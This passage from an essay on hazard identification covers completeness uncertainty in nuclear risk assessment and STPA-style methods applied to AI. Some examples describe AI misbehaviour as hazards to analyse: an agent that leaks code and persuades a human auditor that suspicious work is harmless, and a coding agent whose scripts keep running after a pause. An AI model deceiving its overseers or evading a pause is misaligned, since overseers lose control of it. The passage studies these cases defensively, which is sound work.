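| Someone intended it; nobody did and one copy was enough; nobody did and it took several copies | Nothing | Run many copies together |
| Copies over-order an antibiotic after a late delivery | Almost everything | Simulate 500 copies, one warehouse and a late delivery |

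Even the list with three entries can help testers discover hazards, because an exhaustive division makes it easier to notice a category that has no tests. A tester who notices that the company has no test for accidents involving several copies is already close to finding the drug hazard, though nobody has described it.

But someone has to think of the right question, and "did it take several copies?" seems obvious mainly to people who have the drug accident in mind. More questions also mean more boxes. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 boxes, so a team with time to study 50 would leave 974 unexamined. A single box may also contain many different accidents.

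Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, distinguish two ways of becoming aware of something. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the rent will rise. When she realises that interest rates may change, she splits possibilities she already had, which is *refinement*. When she realises that the landlord may sell, she adds a possibility outside all of them, which is *expansion*. If her list had included "none of the above", realising that the landlord may sell would have been refinement too.

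Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all entry for "everything else" always makes sense. They argue that to understand it, a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. They accept a more modest entry for possibilities she suspects she has left out. Their doubt seems less serious for hazards, because a safety team can define the entry by its outcome. "More than a thousand people die by a route not on this list" is clear enough to bet on, even if it gives testers nothing specific to test.

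### Changing one's beliefs after a discovery

Ordinary Bayesian updating tells people how to revise their probabilities when they learn that something they had already considered is true. It has no rule for adding a possibility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one: when people become aware of something new, they should keep the ratios between their old probabilities the same. For two incompatible possibilities A and B, with P for the old probabilities and P⁺ for the new ones,

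P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose the company estimates how likely each hazard is to be the cause if its model causes a catastrophe next year. It gives 10% to biological weapons, 20% to cyberattacks, 30% to sabotage of oversight and 40% to manipulation of voters. Then someone describes the drug hazard, and the company gives it a third of the total. Under reverse Bayesianism, the old figures all shrink by a third, to 6.7%, 13.3%, 20% and 26.7%, so sabotage is still one and a half times as likely as a cyberattack. The rule does not determine the figure for the drug hazard, which the company has to get another way, such as from a simulation.

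The main objection is that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, which had not occurred to him, and he reasonably comes to think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

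The same could happen to the company. Perhaps it rated sabotage above cyberattacks because its staff had seen many copies act alike and suspected a plan. Once they understand that identical copies react identically to a shortage, they have less reason to suspect a plan, and sabotage might drop below cyberattacks. Naming one hazard would then change how the company ranks the others.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples by describing a two-stage process in which people first revise what they are aware of and then extend their beliefs to cover it. A rule like reverse Bayesianism applies only to the second stage. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule of this kind exists, though the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them.

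These theories all start after someone has noticed the new possibility, so they cannot help anyone find it, but they can help people prepare. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can predict that they will become more aware, especially with a radically new technology, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of. They also argue that a person's present probabilities should equal the average of those she expects to have once she is more aware. Suppose a company puts its yearly risk of catastrophe at 1% and is about to spend six months looking for new hazards. If it sees a one in five chance of finding something that raises the figure to 1.5%, and otherwise expects to stay at 1%, it should report 1.1% now (0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 1%). It is difficult, however, to know how often such searches succeed.

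### How far the distinction holds

Guarantees are possible for some systems. If a model can only answer yes or no to 200 fixed questions, testers can read all 400 possible answers. Even then, they have checked only what the model can output, and may not have imagined what people will do with the answers. Frontier models, by contrast, accept almost any request, and developers connect them to other software, so the only guarantee available is a logical one that gives testers little they can use.

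A procedure can discover a hazard that was already implicit in what its users know, just as players had to discover chess openings that were already implicit in the rules. A sceptic might also say that discovery is an illusion because any hazard a procedure can find must be implicit in this way, but the chess example suggests otherwise.

The sceptic has a point about hazards that need new concepts. Steele and Stefánsson contrast new combinations of familiar ideas, such as a greenhouse effect for the whole planet, with entirely new ideas, such as the electron before the late nineteenth century. A procedure that only recombines known parts could find the drug accident, but it would miss a hazard that nobody has the concepts to describe. Nobody knows how much of the risk from AI comes from such hazards.

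Finding new hazards is also a low standard. A procedure that found one minor new hazard in fifty years would meet that standard, but a developer would be right not to use it. To decide whether a procedure is worth using, a developer needs to know how often it finds new hazards and how much of the total risk they carry. The developer can learn this only from the procedure's record.

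## Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have systematically listed possible accidents since the 1970s, longer than people in most fields. They can also compare their lists with several real accidents. Their main method is *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the frequency of each and add up the frequencies. The usual result is a *core damage frequency*, the expected number of times per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat enough to be damaged.

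### How analysts build a PRA

Analysts first look for *initiating events*, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid. They can do this by drawing a logic diagram that starts with core damage and works down through its possible causes. The core is damaged if the fuel produces too much heat or the plant removes too little. The plant removes too little if water leaks out or the pumps stop, and the diagram continues down to specific failures. Analysts also search the plant's records of faults and shutdowns, and compare their list with those for similar plants. These methods can still miss an event that has never happened and does not follow from the analysts' understanding of the plant.

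Analysts then follow each initiating event forward through an *event tree*, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. To estimate how often a system fails, they use a *fault tree*, which runs backward from the failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it, joined by "and" and "or". According to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), a full set of trees for a real reactor might have billions of paths. Analysts therefore have to choose a small part to study.

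Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the plant runs on batteries, and one time in ten the crew does not restore power before the batteries are empty. Core damage by this route has a yearly frequency of

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or 2 in a million. This assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flooded basement or a bad batch of fuel disables both of them together on one occasion in 500, that adds 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001, which is five times as much. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

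The analysts repeat this for every initiating event on the list and add up the results:

core damage frequency = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

Here f is the yearly frequency of an initiating event and p is the probability that it leads to core damage.

The method covers some unnamed hazards. The figure of one failure in 50 comes from records of real generators, so it includes failures that nobody understood or expected, and analysts don't need to list every way a generator can break. But this works only for causes common enough to appear in the records, and it doesn't cover an unlisted cause that disables several parts at once or an unlisted initiating event.

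### The part of the risk that the sum leaves out

The true core damage frequency has two parts:

total = listed scenarios + omitted scenarios

Suppose analysts calculate that the listed scenarios cause core damage once in 100,000 years, give or take 10%. If the omitted scenarios cause it once in 10 million years, the total is only 1% higher than the calculated figure. If they cause it once in 10,000 years, the total is eleven times the calculated figure. The analysts could spend another year collecting data on generators and reduce their error from 10% to 1%, but they still wouldn't know which case applied to their plant.

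Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how plant owners and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should deal with this. Engineers know the document as NUREG-1855. It sets aside pure chance, which a PRA already represents, and divides the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into three kinds. (The division dates from the 1980s and is the work of Vesely and Rasmuson, according to Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.)

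- *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers, such as how often a generator fails. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation.
- *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how the seals on a pump behave once they lose cooling. Analysts try the credible alternatives and check whether any would change the decision.
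- *Completeness uncertainty* concerns whatever the PRA leaves out.

Drouin and colleagues split completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. Here, known omissions include a missing earthquake analysis, shutdown accidents that analysts skipped, and scenarios they judged negligible. Ageing equipment and the way a company is run are harder to classify, because engineers know that both affect safety but have not agreed on how to include either in a PRA.

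For a known omission, analysts first try *screening*, or showing that the hazard is irrelevant to the plant or too rare to matter. If that fails, they can try *bounding*, or making assumptions so pessimistic that the true risk must be lower. For example, if a large aircraft is expected to hit a plant once in 10 million years, an analyst can assume that every such crash destroys the core. This adds 1 in 10 million to the estimated annual risk of core damage and avoids the need to model crashes in detail.

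Nobody can do this for a hazard that has no description, because there is nothing to be pessimistic about. Drouin and colleagues say so plainly. They give known omissions a chapter of detailed instructions, and for unknown ones they point to other methods, such as safety margins, which make equipment stronger than the expected accidents require. They also recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action after a decision. (NASA goes further and sets aside a numerical margin for unknown risk.)

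The nuclear industry still deals with unnamed hazards mostly through safety margins and defence in depth, which are older than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). According to *PRA*, a lecture by Apostolakis (2005) on the history of the subject, these measures entered the regulations when nobody could quantify the uncertainty.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the team, which studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Before the study, Stephen Hanauer, a senior official, had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's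 *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him and adds that no regulatory report ever had a harsher reception.

The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The group thought the method was sound but the error bands were much too narrow, and they could not tell whether the main figure was too high or too low.

One of the reviewers' examples concerns three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also causes the other two to fail, all three fail together one time in a million. Rasmussen's team did not know which was right, so it took the geometric mean of the two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness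 of this procedure "boggles the mind". The team had listed the joint failure of the rods as a hazard, but its estimate of the probability depended mostly on which average it chose.

The reviewers wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when building event trees and fault trees. They thought analysts should aim instead to show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. An omission was significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one that large in the three years since the study, and some of the reviewers concluded that unidentified accidents would add at most a small multiple of the calculated risk. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

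One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown accidents in such a complex system and be confident that the total was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. That limit was loose, because several hundred reactor-years of commercial operation without a core melt could not rule out a rate dozens of times higher than the one Rasmussen's team had calculated. The hopeful reviewers relied mostly on the fact that nobody had found a large omission in three years.

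The nuclear industry's research institute was more confident in the study's results. Its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study underestimated risk by a factor of less than four, if at all, and probably overestimated it. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

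### Three accidents

In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled safety systems meant to back each other up. After five and a half hours, the crew had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water reaching the reactor came from a small pump designed for another purpose. The crew repaired the valves in time to save the core.

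This hazard had already been named. Existing rules required plants to keep cables apart so that a fire in one tray could not disable redundant systems, and Browns Ferry had broken those rules. But Rasmussen's team underrated the hazard, judging that fires contributed very little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues did not accept that conclusion.

The team later calculated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. To get this figure, it treated the failure of the last four valves as random, although they had failed because they ran out of compressed air. The reviewers pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that went 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 on the next tank.

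In March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling.

Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a pump stopping) were important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. In this case, the regulator had underrated a hazard that the PRA had broadly identified.

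The particular mistake is a less clear case. The reviewers had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse, and that the team might have overlooked some event trees involving human error. The only pressurised-water reactor the study analysed in detail also came from a different manufacturer than Three Mile Island's. However, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve in 1977, at low power and without harm. The industry therefore already knew of the scenario, although the crew at Three Mile Island did not.

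In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The tsunami that followed flooded its backup power equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had published a list of known causes of multiple failures that included floods and tsunamis. Bensi and colleagues note that Rasmussen's team had identified a total loss of alternating-current power as potentially a major source of risk. France had a near miss in December 1999, when a storm drove water over and around the dyke at the Blayais plant, cut two units off from outside power, knocked out safety pumps and blocked access to the site. *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (Siu, 2020) calls this a precursor of Fukushima and says that analysts sometimes dismissed external floods before 2011. In 2008, engineers working for the Fukushima plant's owner calculated that a tsunami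 could rise above 15 metres, far higher than the site, but the company asked for more study and did not build a higher wall.

The hazard had been named, but some PRAs left it out and the plant's owner underestimated it. Many details of the accident were probably missing from every analysis. A typical American PRA covered one reactor at a time, whereas at Fukushima, explosions and radiation from one reactor delayed work on the others. Bensi and colleagues also warn that specialists who study earthquakes, wind and floods separately may miss their combined effects. A high enough sea wall would still have prevented the accident, even if no one had foreseen these details.

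Each of the three accidents began with a hazard that someone had already at least partly named. This suggests that in a mature industry, most of the risk missing from assessments comes from hazards that people have described and then neglected. But three accidents are a small sample, and hindsight makes earlier warnings easy to find. The reviewers' list of known causes had only eight entries, including "human error", so almost any accident would match one of them.

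### Predicted and observed frequencies

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had three accidents with serious core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima counts as one accident because a single tsunami caused it, but it damaged three reactors, so the total number of damaged reactors is five. Both counts leave out smaller fuel melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

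One of the calculated figures in the table comes from the Reactor Safety Study, and *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) reports the other two. The last column gives the number of accidents to expect if every reactor had been as safe as calculated.

| Figure | Core damage per reactor-year | Accidents in 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, counting reactors | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| Observed, counting accidents | 1 in 6,700 | 3 |
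| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| Figure often cited before 2011 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Areva's estimate for its EPR reactor | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.01 |

Three accidents are only weak evidence against the Reactor Safety Study's figure. If that figure were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be only about 1 in 900, so 1 in 100,000 was almost certainly too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

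A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could still be right for some reactors. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis, an engineer who became an NRC commissioner, distinguishes PRA, which starts from scenarios and data on components, from what he calls global statistical analysis, which counts accidents at whole plants. Such a count treats all reactors in all years as alike, although Chernobyl had a design that most countries never used and many plants made changes after each accident. A PRA can account for an extra generator or a higher wall. The EPR figure is for a new design, so a count of accidents at older reactors cannot refute it.

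A PRA can give too low a total because it leaves scenarios out or because it underestimates the risk from those it includes. The accidents suggest that both happened, so the gap between the observed and calculated figures does not measure completeness uncertainty alone. Even if no core damage so far came from a fully unnamed hazard, such hazards could still cause core damage once in 6,700 reactor-years, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20,000. That rate is fifteen times what the often-cited figure allows for all causes together, so the whole history of nuclear power is too short to show that the risk from unnamed hazards is small.

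### Whether an incomplete PRA is still useful

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems are so complex that serious accidents are normal. As Downer explains the argument, we should expect a billion-to-one accident if there are billions of ways for one to happen. Suppose a plant could melt down in a million ways, each with a yearly chance of one in a billion. It would melt down about once in a thousand years, yet each accident would look too unlikely to be worth listing.

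PRA partly addresses the problem Perrow raised. Analysts don't have to list every possible failure separately, because a fault tree groups thousands of them under an entry such as "pump fails". Lewis and colleagues also found that Rasmussen's team had identified some important accidents involving several simultaneous failures, so in principle the method can find them. But the team had studied only the event trees that initially looked reasonably probable, and the reviewers warned that a common cause could make a discarded tree more probable than it had looked. Perrow's argument is strongest for accidents in those discarded trees.

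Downer's own objection is that all technical knowledge involves some ambiguity, which engineers can usually manage, but which becomes crippling when they claim that something almost never happens. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the EPR calculation overlooks something that would melt the core once in 10,000 years. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in a million per year, more than the whole calculated figure of 1 in 1.6 million. To accept the calculated figure, one would need to be far more than 99% sure that the analysts had missed nothing of that size.

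*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a statistical study of past accidents, similarly objects that scenario-based methods are known to predict events poorly. Downer is also troubled by how officials use the results. He says they don't prepare for a meltdown because they treat it as too improbable to discuss. The emergency plans at Fukushima did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater, and workers borrowed torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. After each accident, experts explain why it was an exception, and the calculations are still treated as authoritative.

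Practitioners can reply that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is useful even if nobody believes its estimate of total risk. Rasmussen's team found that a check-valve problem was the largest single source of core-melt risk in the pressurised-water reactor it studied. By 1978 the problem had been fixed in the reactors that had it, and the repair was worthwhile even if the assessment had missed a hazard elsewhere in the plant. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended using PRA to compare accidents and set priorities, but advised against using it for absolute probabilities without adequate data.

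Risk assessments can also leave out things that reduce risk. Rasmussen's team made little allowance for people improvising during an accident, as the crew at Browns Ferry did. According to Siu, one standard American analysis put the start of core damage at one hour after a plant lost all power. At two of the Fukushima reactors it took 52 and 89 hours. Errors like these make the estimated risk from the listed hazards too high, and nobody knows how far they offset the hazards left out.

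The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed". In Siu's account, probabilistic risk assessment is one of five considerations, alongside existing regulations, defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring. In the NRC document *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"*, the agency's safety advisers rejected a demand to stop using risk information until its quality improved. They said that nobody ever manages a risk by taking all possible measures against it.

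Much of this is compatible with Downer's view. He acknowledges that engineers discuss the limits of PRA among themselves, but objects that they drop the caveats when they speak to politicians and the public. The practitioners have the better case on using PRA to rank accidents and find things to repair, but Downer's is stronger on any claim that the total risk is tiny, because such a claim depends on the risk omitted from the PRA being tiny too, and the PRA contains no evidence about that.

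### What reactors have that AI systems lack

A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so analysts can draw its fault trees once and then correct them. AI developers replace their models every few months, and customers constantly connect them to new software. The invented drug-ordering accident depends on how many hospitals use the model, which could change within weeks. Even in the nuclear industry, Drouin and colleagues warn that some of their numerical screening criteria may not apply to new types of reactor.

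Reactor analysts have decades of data on pumps, valves and generators, which let a probabilistic risk assessment include causes of failure that nobody has named. AI developers have plenty of records of how their models behave, but a failure rate from an old model may not hold for the next. Copies of a model are also not independent in the way two generators mostly are, because they share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Common-cause failure, which is the hardest part of the calculation for a reactor, is therefore the ordinary case for AI.

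Finally, reactor analysts know from the physics where most of the radioactive material is and that the fuel must normally overheat before much of that material can escape, so they can work backward from overheating. No one has found an event that must precede every AI catastrophe, although OpenAI was looking for something similar with its tripwires in 2023. No part breaks in the drug accident, so a fault tree made of broken parts would leave it out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues have adapted PRA to AI, but anyone who uses it there has to find the scenarios without a known event to work backward from.

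## Methods that generate hazards from a model of the system

Safety engineers have several ways to search for hazards without starting from a known accident. They describe a system as a set of flows, parts or commands and ask the same short list of questions about each one. The questions can lead a team to a hazard that none of its members had in mind. Someone still has to recognise that an answer describes a hazard, but that is easier than thinking of the hazard unprompted.

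### HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis

*HAZOP*, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts go through a drawing of the plant pipe by pipe and combine quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure with guide words like "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late".

For a pipe that carries acid from a storage tank to a reaction vessel, "no flow" suggests familiar problems such as a stopped pump. "Reverse flow" is less obvious, because the pipe was built to carry liquid only toward the vessel. If the pressure in the vessel rises above the pressure in the tank, the hot mixture can run back into the tank and react with the rest of the acid. The analysts then look for causes and existing safeguards, and might recommend a one-way valve.

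With 40 pipes, three quantities and seven guide words, there are 840 combinations. Many are harmless and some, like "reverse temperature", make no sense. But analysts who skipped combinations that looked unpromising would be relying on their imagination again.

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system or step of a procedure can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) argues that the scores are only rankings, so their product has no clear meaning. For example, a rare, serious failure that scores 8, 3 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as a common, minor one that scores 3, 8 and 8.

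FMEA would probably miss the runaway drug orders. Every copy of the model orders medicine as its developers intended, so a team that lists the ways a copy can fail would find nothing wrong. HAZOP has a better chance, since an analyst can apply the guide word "more" to the flow of orders.

### STPA and an example

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for accidents in which every part may work as designed. Analysts treat a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

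1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, which dangerous states could lead to them, and where the system's boundary lies.
2. They draw the controllers, the commands (called *control actions*) and the feedback.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for the wrong length of time.
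4. They work out why each of these *unsafe control actions* might happen.

STPA practitioners use "hazard" only for the dangerous states in stage 1, but the unsafe control actions and their causes are also hazards in the wider sense.

Suppose an AI coding agent is moving an online shop's records to a new database. An engineer watches a log of its work and can pause it. The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customers' orders, and the control action is "pause the agent".

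| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the engineer does not pause the agent? | It goes on deleting orders that it has mistaken for duplicates |
| What if the engineer pauses it wrongly? | It stops after removing some orders from the old database and before writing them to the new one |
| What if the pause comes at the wrong time? | The nightly backup has already replaced the last good copy of the orders |
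| What if the pause has the wrong length? | The agent starts again before anyone has corrected its instructions |

Most people who worry about AI agents would think of the first case. The second is easier to miss because pausing the agent is supposed to be safe. This second case suggests a requirement that the agent always finish or undo a transfer before it stops.

In the final stage, the analysts might ask why the engineer would fail to stop the deletions. The log might contain only the agent's own summaries, or the engineer might believe the agent is working on a test copy. The engineer might also press pause, but scripts that the agent started earlier keep running. Engineers can test for each of these problems, and the analysts can find them without starting from a story about an AI disaster.

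### How far different teams agree

If the questions largely determined which hazards a team found, two teams with the same diagram should produce similar lists. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested this at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams of five, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram with the same facilitators. One team spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours on a *structured what-if technique*, in which the facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong.

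| | What-if team | FMEA team |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA team gave the highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to pursue, and the what-if team had fully matched none of them. So the teams' lists differed on serious hazards too. The differences may partly reflect the teams' different methods and hours. Matching hazards also takes judgement, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

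Teams using the same method can still find different hazards. Shebl and colleagues recruited two hospital teams to apply FMEA to the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team named 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. With so little overlap, there are probably many more failures that neither team found, and statisticians can try to estimate how many.

There is some evidence that STPA finds more than the older methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared it with FMEA and fault trees on safety-critical software. STPA users scored 12% higher for effectiveness than FMEA users and 21% higher than fault tree users. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively, which may explain some of the advantage.

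Even so, four out of five members of the FMEA team at the warfarin service said the workshop had shown them hazards they hadn't known about. These methods do bring new hazards to people's attention, but the low overlap shows that one workshop finds only some of them.

### Comparing the lists with real events

A better test is to compare the causes that analysts identify with what people report going wrong over a system's lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests this comparison but warns that such studies are hard to carry out.

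Shebl and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took 22 incidents with the two antibiotics that hospital staff had reported over three years, and found that the FMEA teams had named the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which was already recorded in the hospitals' own database. The teams' flow chart did not cause the oversight, because a researcher who watched the wards recorded the same main steps. The teams had to think up the ways each step could fail, and they overlooked the simplest one. A guide word such as "no", or STPA's question about a command that nobody gives, would have directed them to it.

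STPA's developers have put it through blind tests, in which the analysts do not know what went wrong. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) describes a test on a turbine that drives an emergency cooling pump at a nuclear plant. The turbine's control system had caused trouble in a real event although no component had failed. Using STPA, the analysts identified the problem: the controller could open a steam valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, for instance because a start signal had come at the wrong moment.

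This is a success for a method that doesn't assume a broken part. But the analysis lists more than a dozen possible causes for that one command, including faulty sensors and corrupted signals. A long list has a good chance of containing the right answer, so the result would be more convincing with a count of false alarms.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a larger trial with specialists from the American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's civil aviation agency and NASA. The specialists applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments, and did not see records of problems in operation until afterwards. They found real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that the earlier teams had missed.

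Most of the specialists also thought STPA would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice, but that opinion deserves less weight because they already knew about the crashes. The report's findings also come largely from surveys of the participants, and Thomas is one of STPA's developers. Still, finding flaws that professional teams had overlooked is stronger evidence for STPA than a high score in a classroom exercise.

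Results also depend on who does the work. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a US government project whose STPA had disappointed its sponsors. The project scored zero on 57 of the 70 items on a checklist based on an industry standard. The engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator. Thomas and Young blame the poor results on incorrect and incomplete execution, and the checklist scores support that explanation. But if every failure of STPA is blamed on the team, no trial can show that the method doesn't work.

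### Applying the methods to AI

Mylius observes that frontier developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe a systematic method for identifying hazards. To show what such a method could add, he applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company uses a language-model agent for research, doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop it from leaking sensitive code.

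He explored four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. In a third, a software bug stops a memory reset from working. A team that tested only the model's capabilities could easily miss the delayed shutdown, because it comes from how the company makes decisions.

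The analysis started from 18 dangerous states, taken from a threat model that Mylius assumed the company already had. STPA therefore identified new routes to known dangers. These routes matter because each may need its own safeguard, but the demonstration doesn't show that STPA can find a new kind of catastrophe. Mylius also selected the four cases to illustrate the method, and the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so the demonstration did not compare two finished analyses.

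Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA need not take much staff time. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, a system that engineers understand much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues covers more ground. Instead of control actions, assessors go through four kinds of *aspect*: what the AI system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do (its *affordances*), and which parts of society or nature it could affect. They examine these aspects in three ways:

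- In *bottleneck analysis*, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harms become possible.
- In *competence-incompetence analysis*, they look for harm from things the system does well, harm from its mistakes, and combinations of the two.
- In *aspect interaction analysis*, they ask how the risks from one aspect could make those from another worse.

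Assessors might find the drug accident this way. The ability to place orders is an affordance, and its plausible maximum is a model that orders medicine for every hospital in the country. But an assessor could just as easily imagine one copy of the model making enormous purchases, and would then look for fraud or waste instead.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they accept shallower analysis in exchange for breadth. Their broad categories are meant to provide full coverage, but the individual hazards within them are only examples. Assessors must add their own, with help from incident databases, experts and language models. At that level, assessors still rely partly on scenarios they remember, although the categories prompt them to look in places they might have neglected. The number of interactions also grows quickly, since 100 aspects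 form 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three.

Language models could do some of this tedious work. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and STPA question. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe case or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a question. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These figures are only counts, and a long list may contain many useless entries.

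Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design, and checked whether the results covered 29 safety principles they had drawn up for such tools. A strong pair of models covered 26, and a weaker pair only 15, so the choice of model matters a lot even when software supplies all the questions. The experiment tested whether models could rediscover principles already written down, and scored the results by matching words and phrases, so it is weaker evidence that models can find something new.

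### Complete only relative to the model

The blank entries ensure that the language model covers every control action in the diagram. But the language model also draws the diagram, which may be incomplete. If the diagram leaves out a controller, the tool creates no entries for it. Human analysts can likewise answer every question about their model of the system and still miss a hazard that involves something outside it.

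The drug accident shows how much depends on the drawing. Suppose analysts ask of each version below what happens if a copy orders more than its hospital needs:

| What the analysts draw | What they are likely to find |
|---|---|
| One copy, one hospital and one warehouse | The hospital wastes money |
| Many copies, each with its own warehouse | Many hospitals waste money |
| Many copies, one warehouse, and the delivery times that each copy sees | Extra orders delay other deliveries, which leads other copies to order more |

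An analyst could find the accident only from the third drawing. Engineers tend to draw the connections they built, and nobody built a connection between the hospitals' copies. The copies affect one another because they share the same stock. An analyst who thought to add that link would already have discovered much of the hazard.

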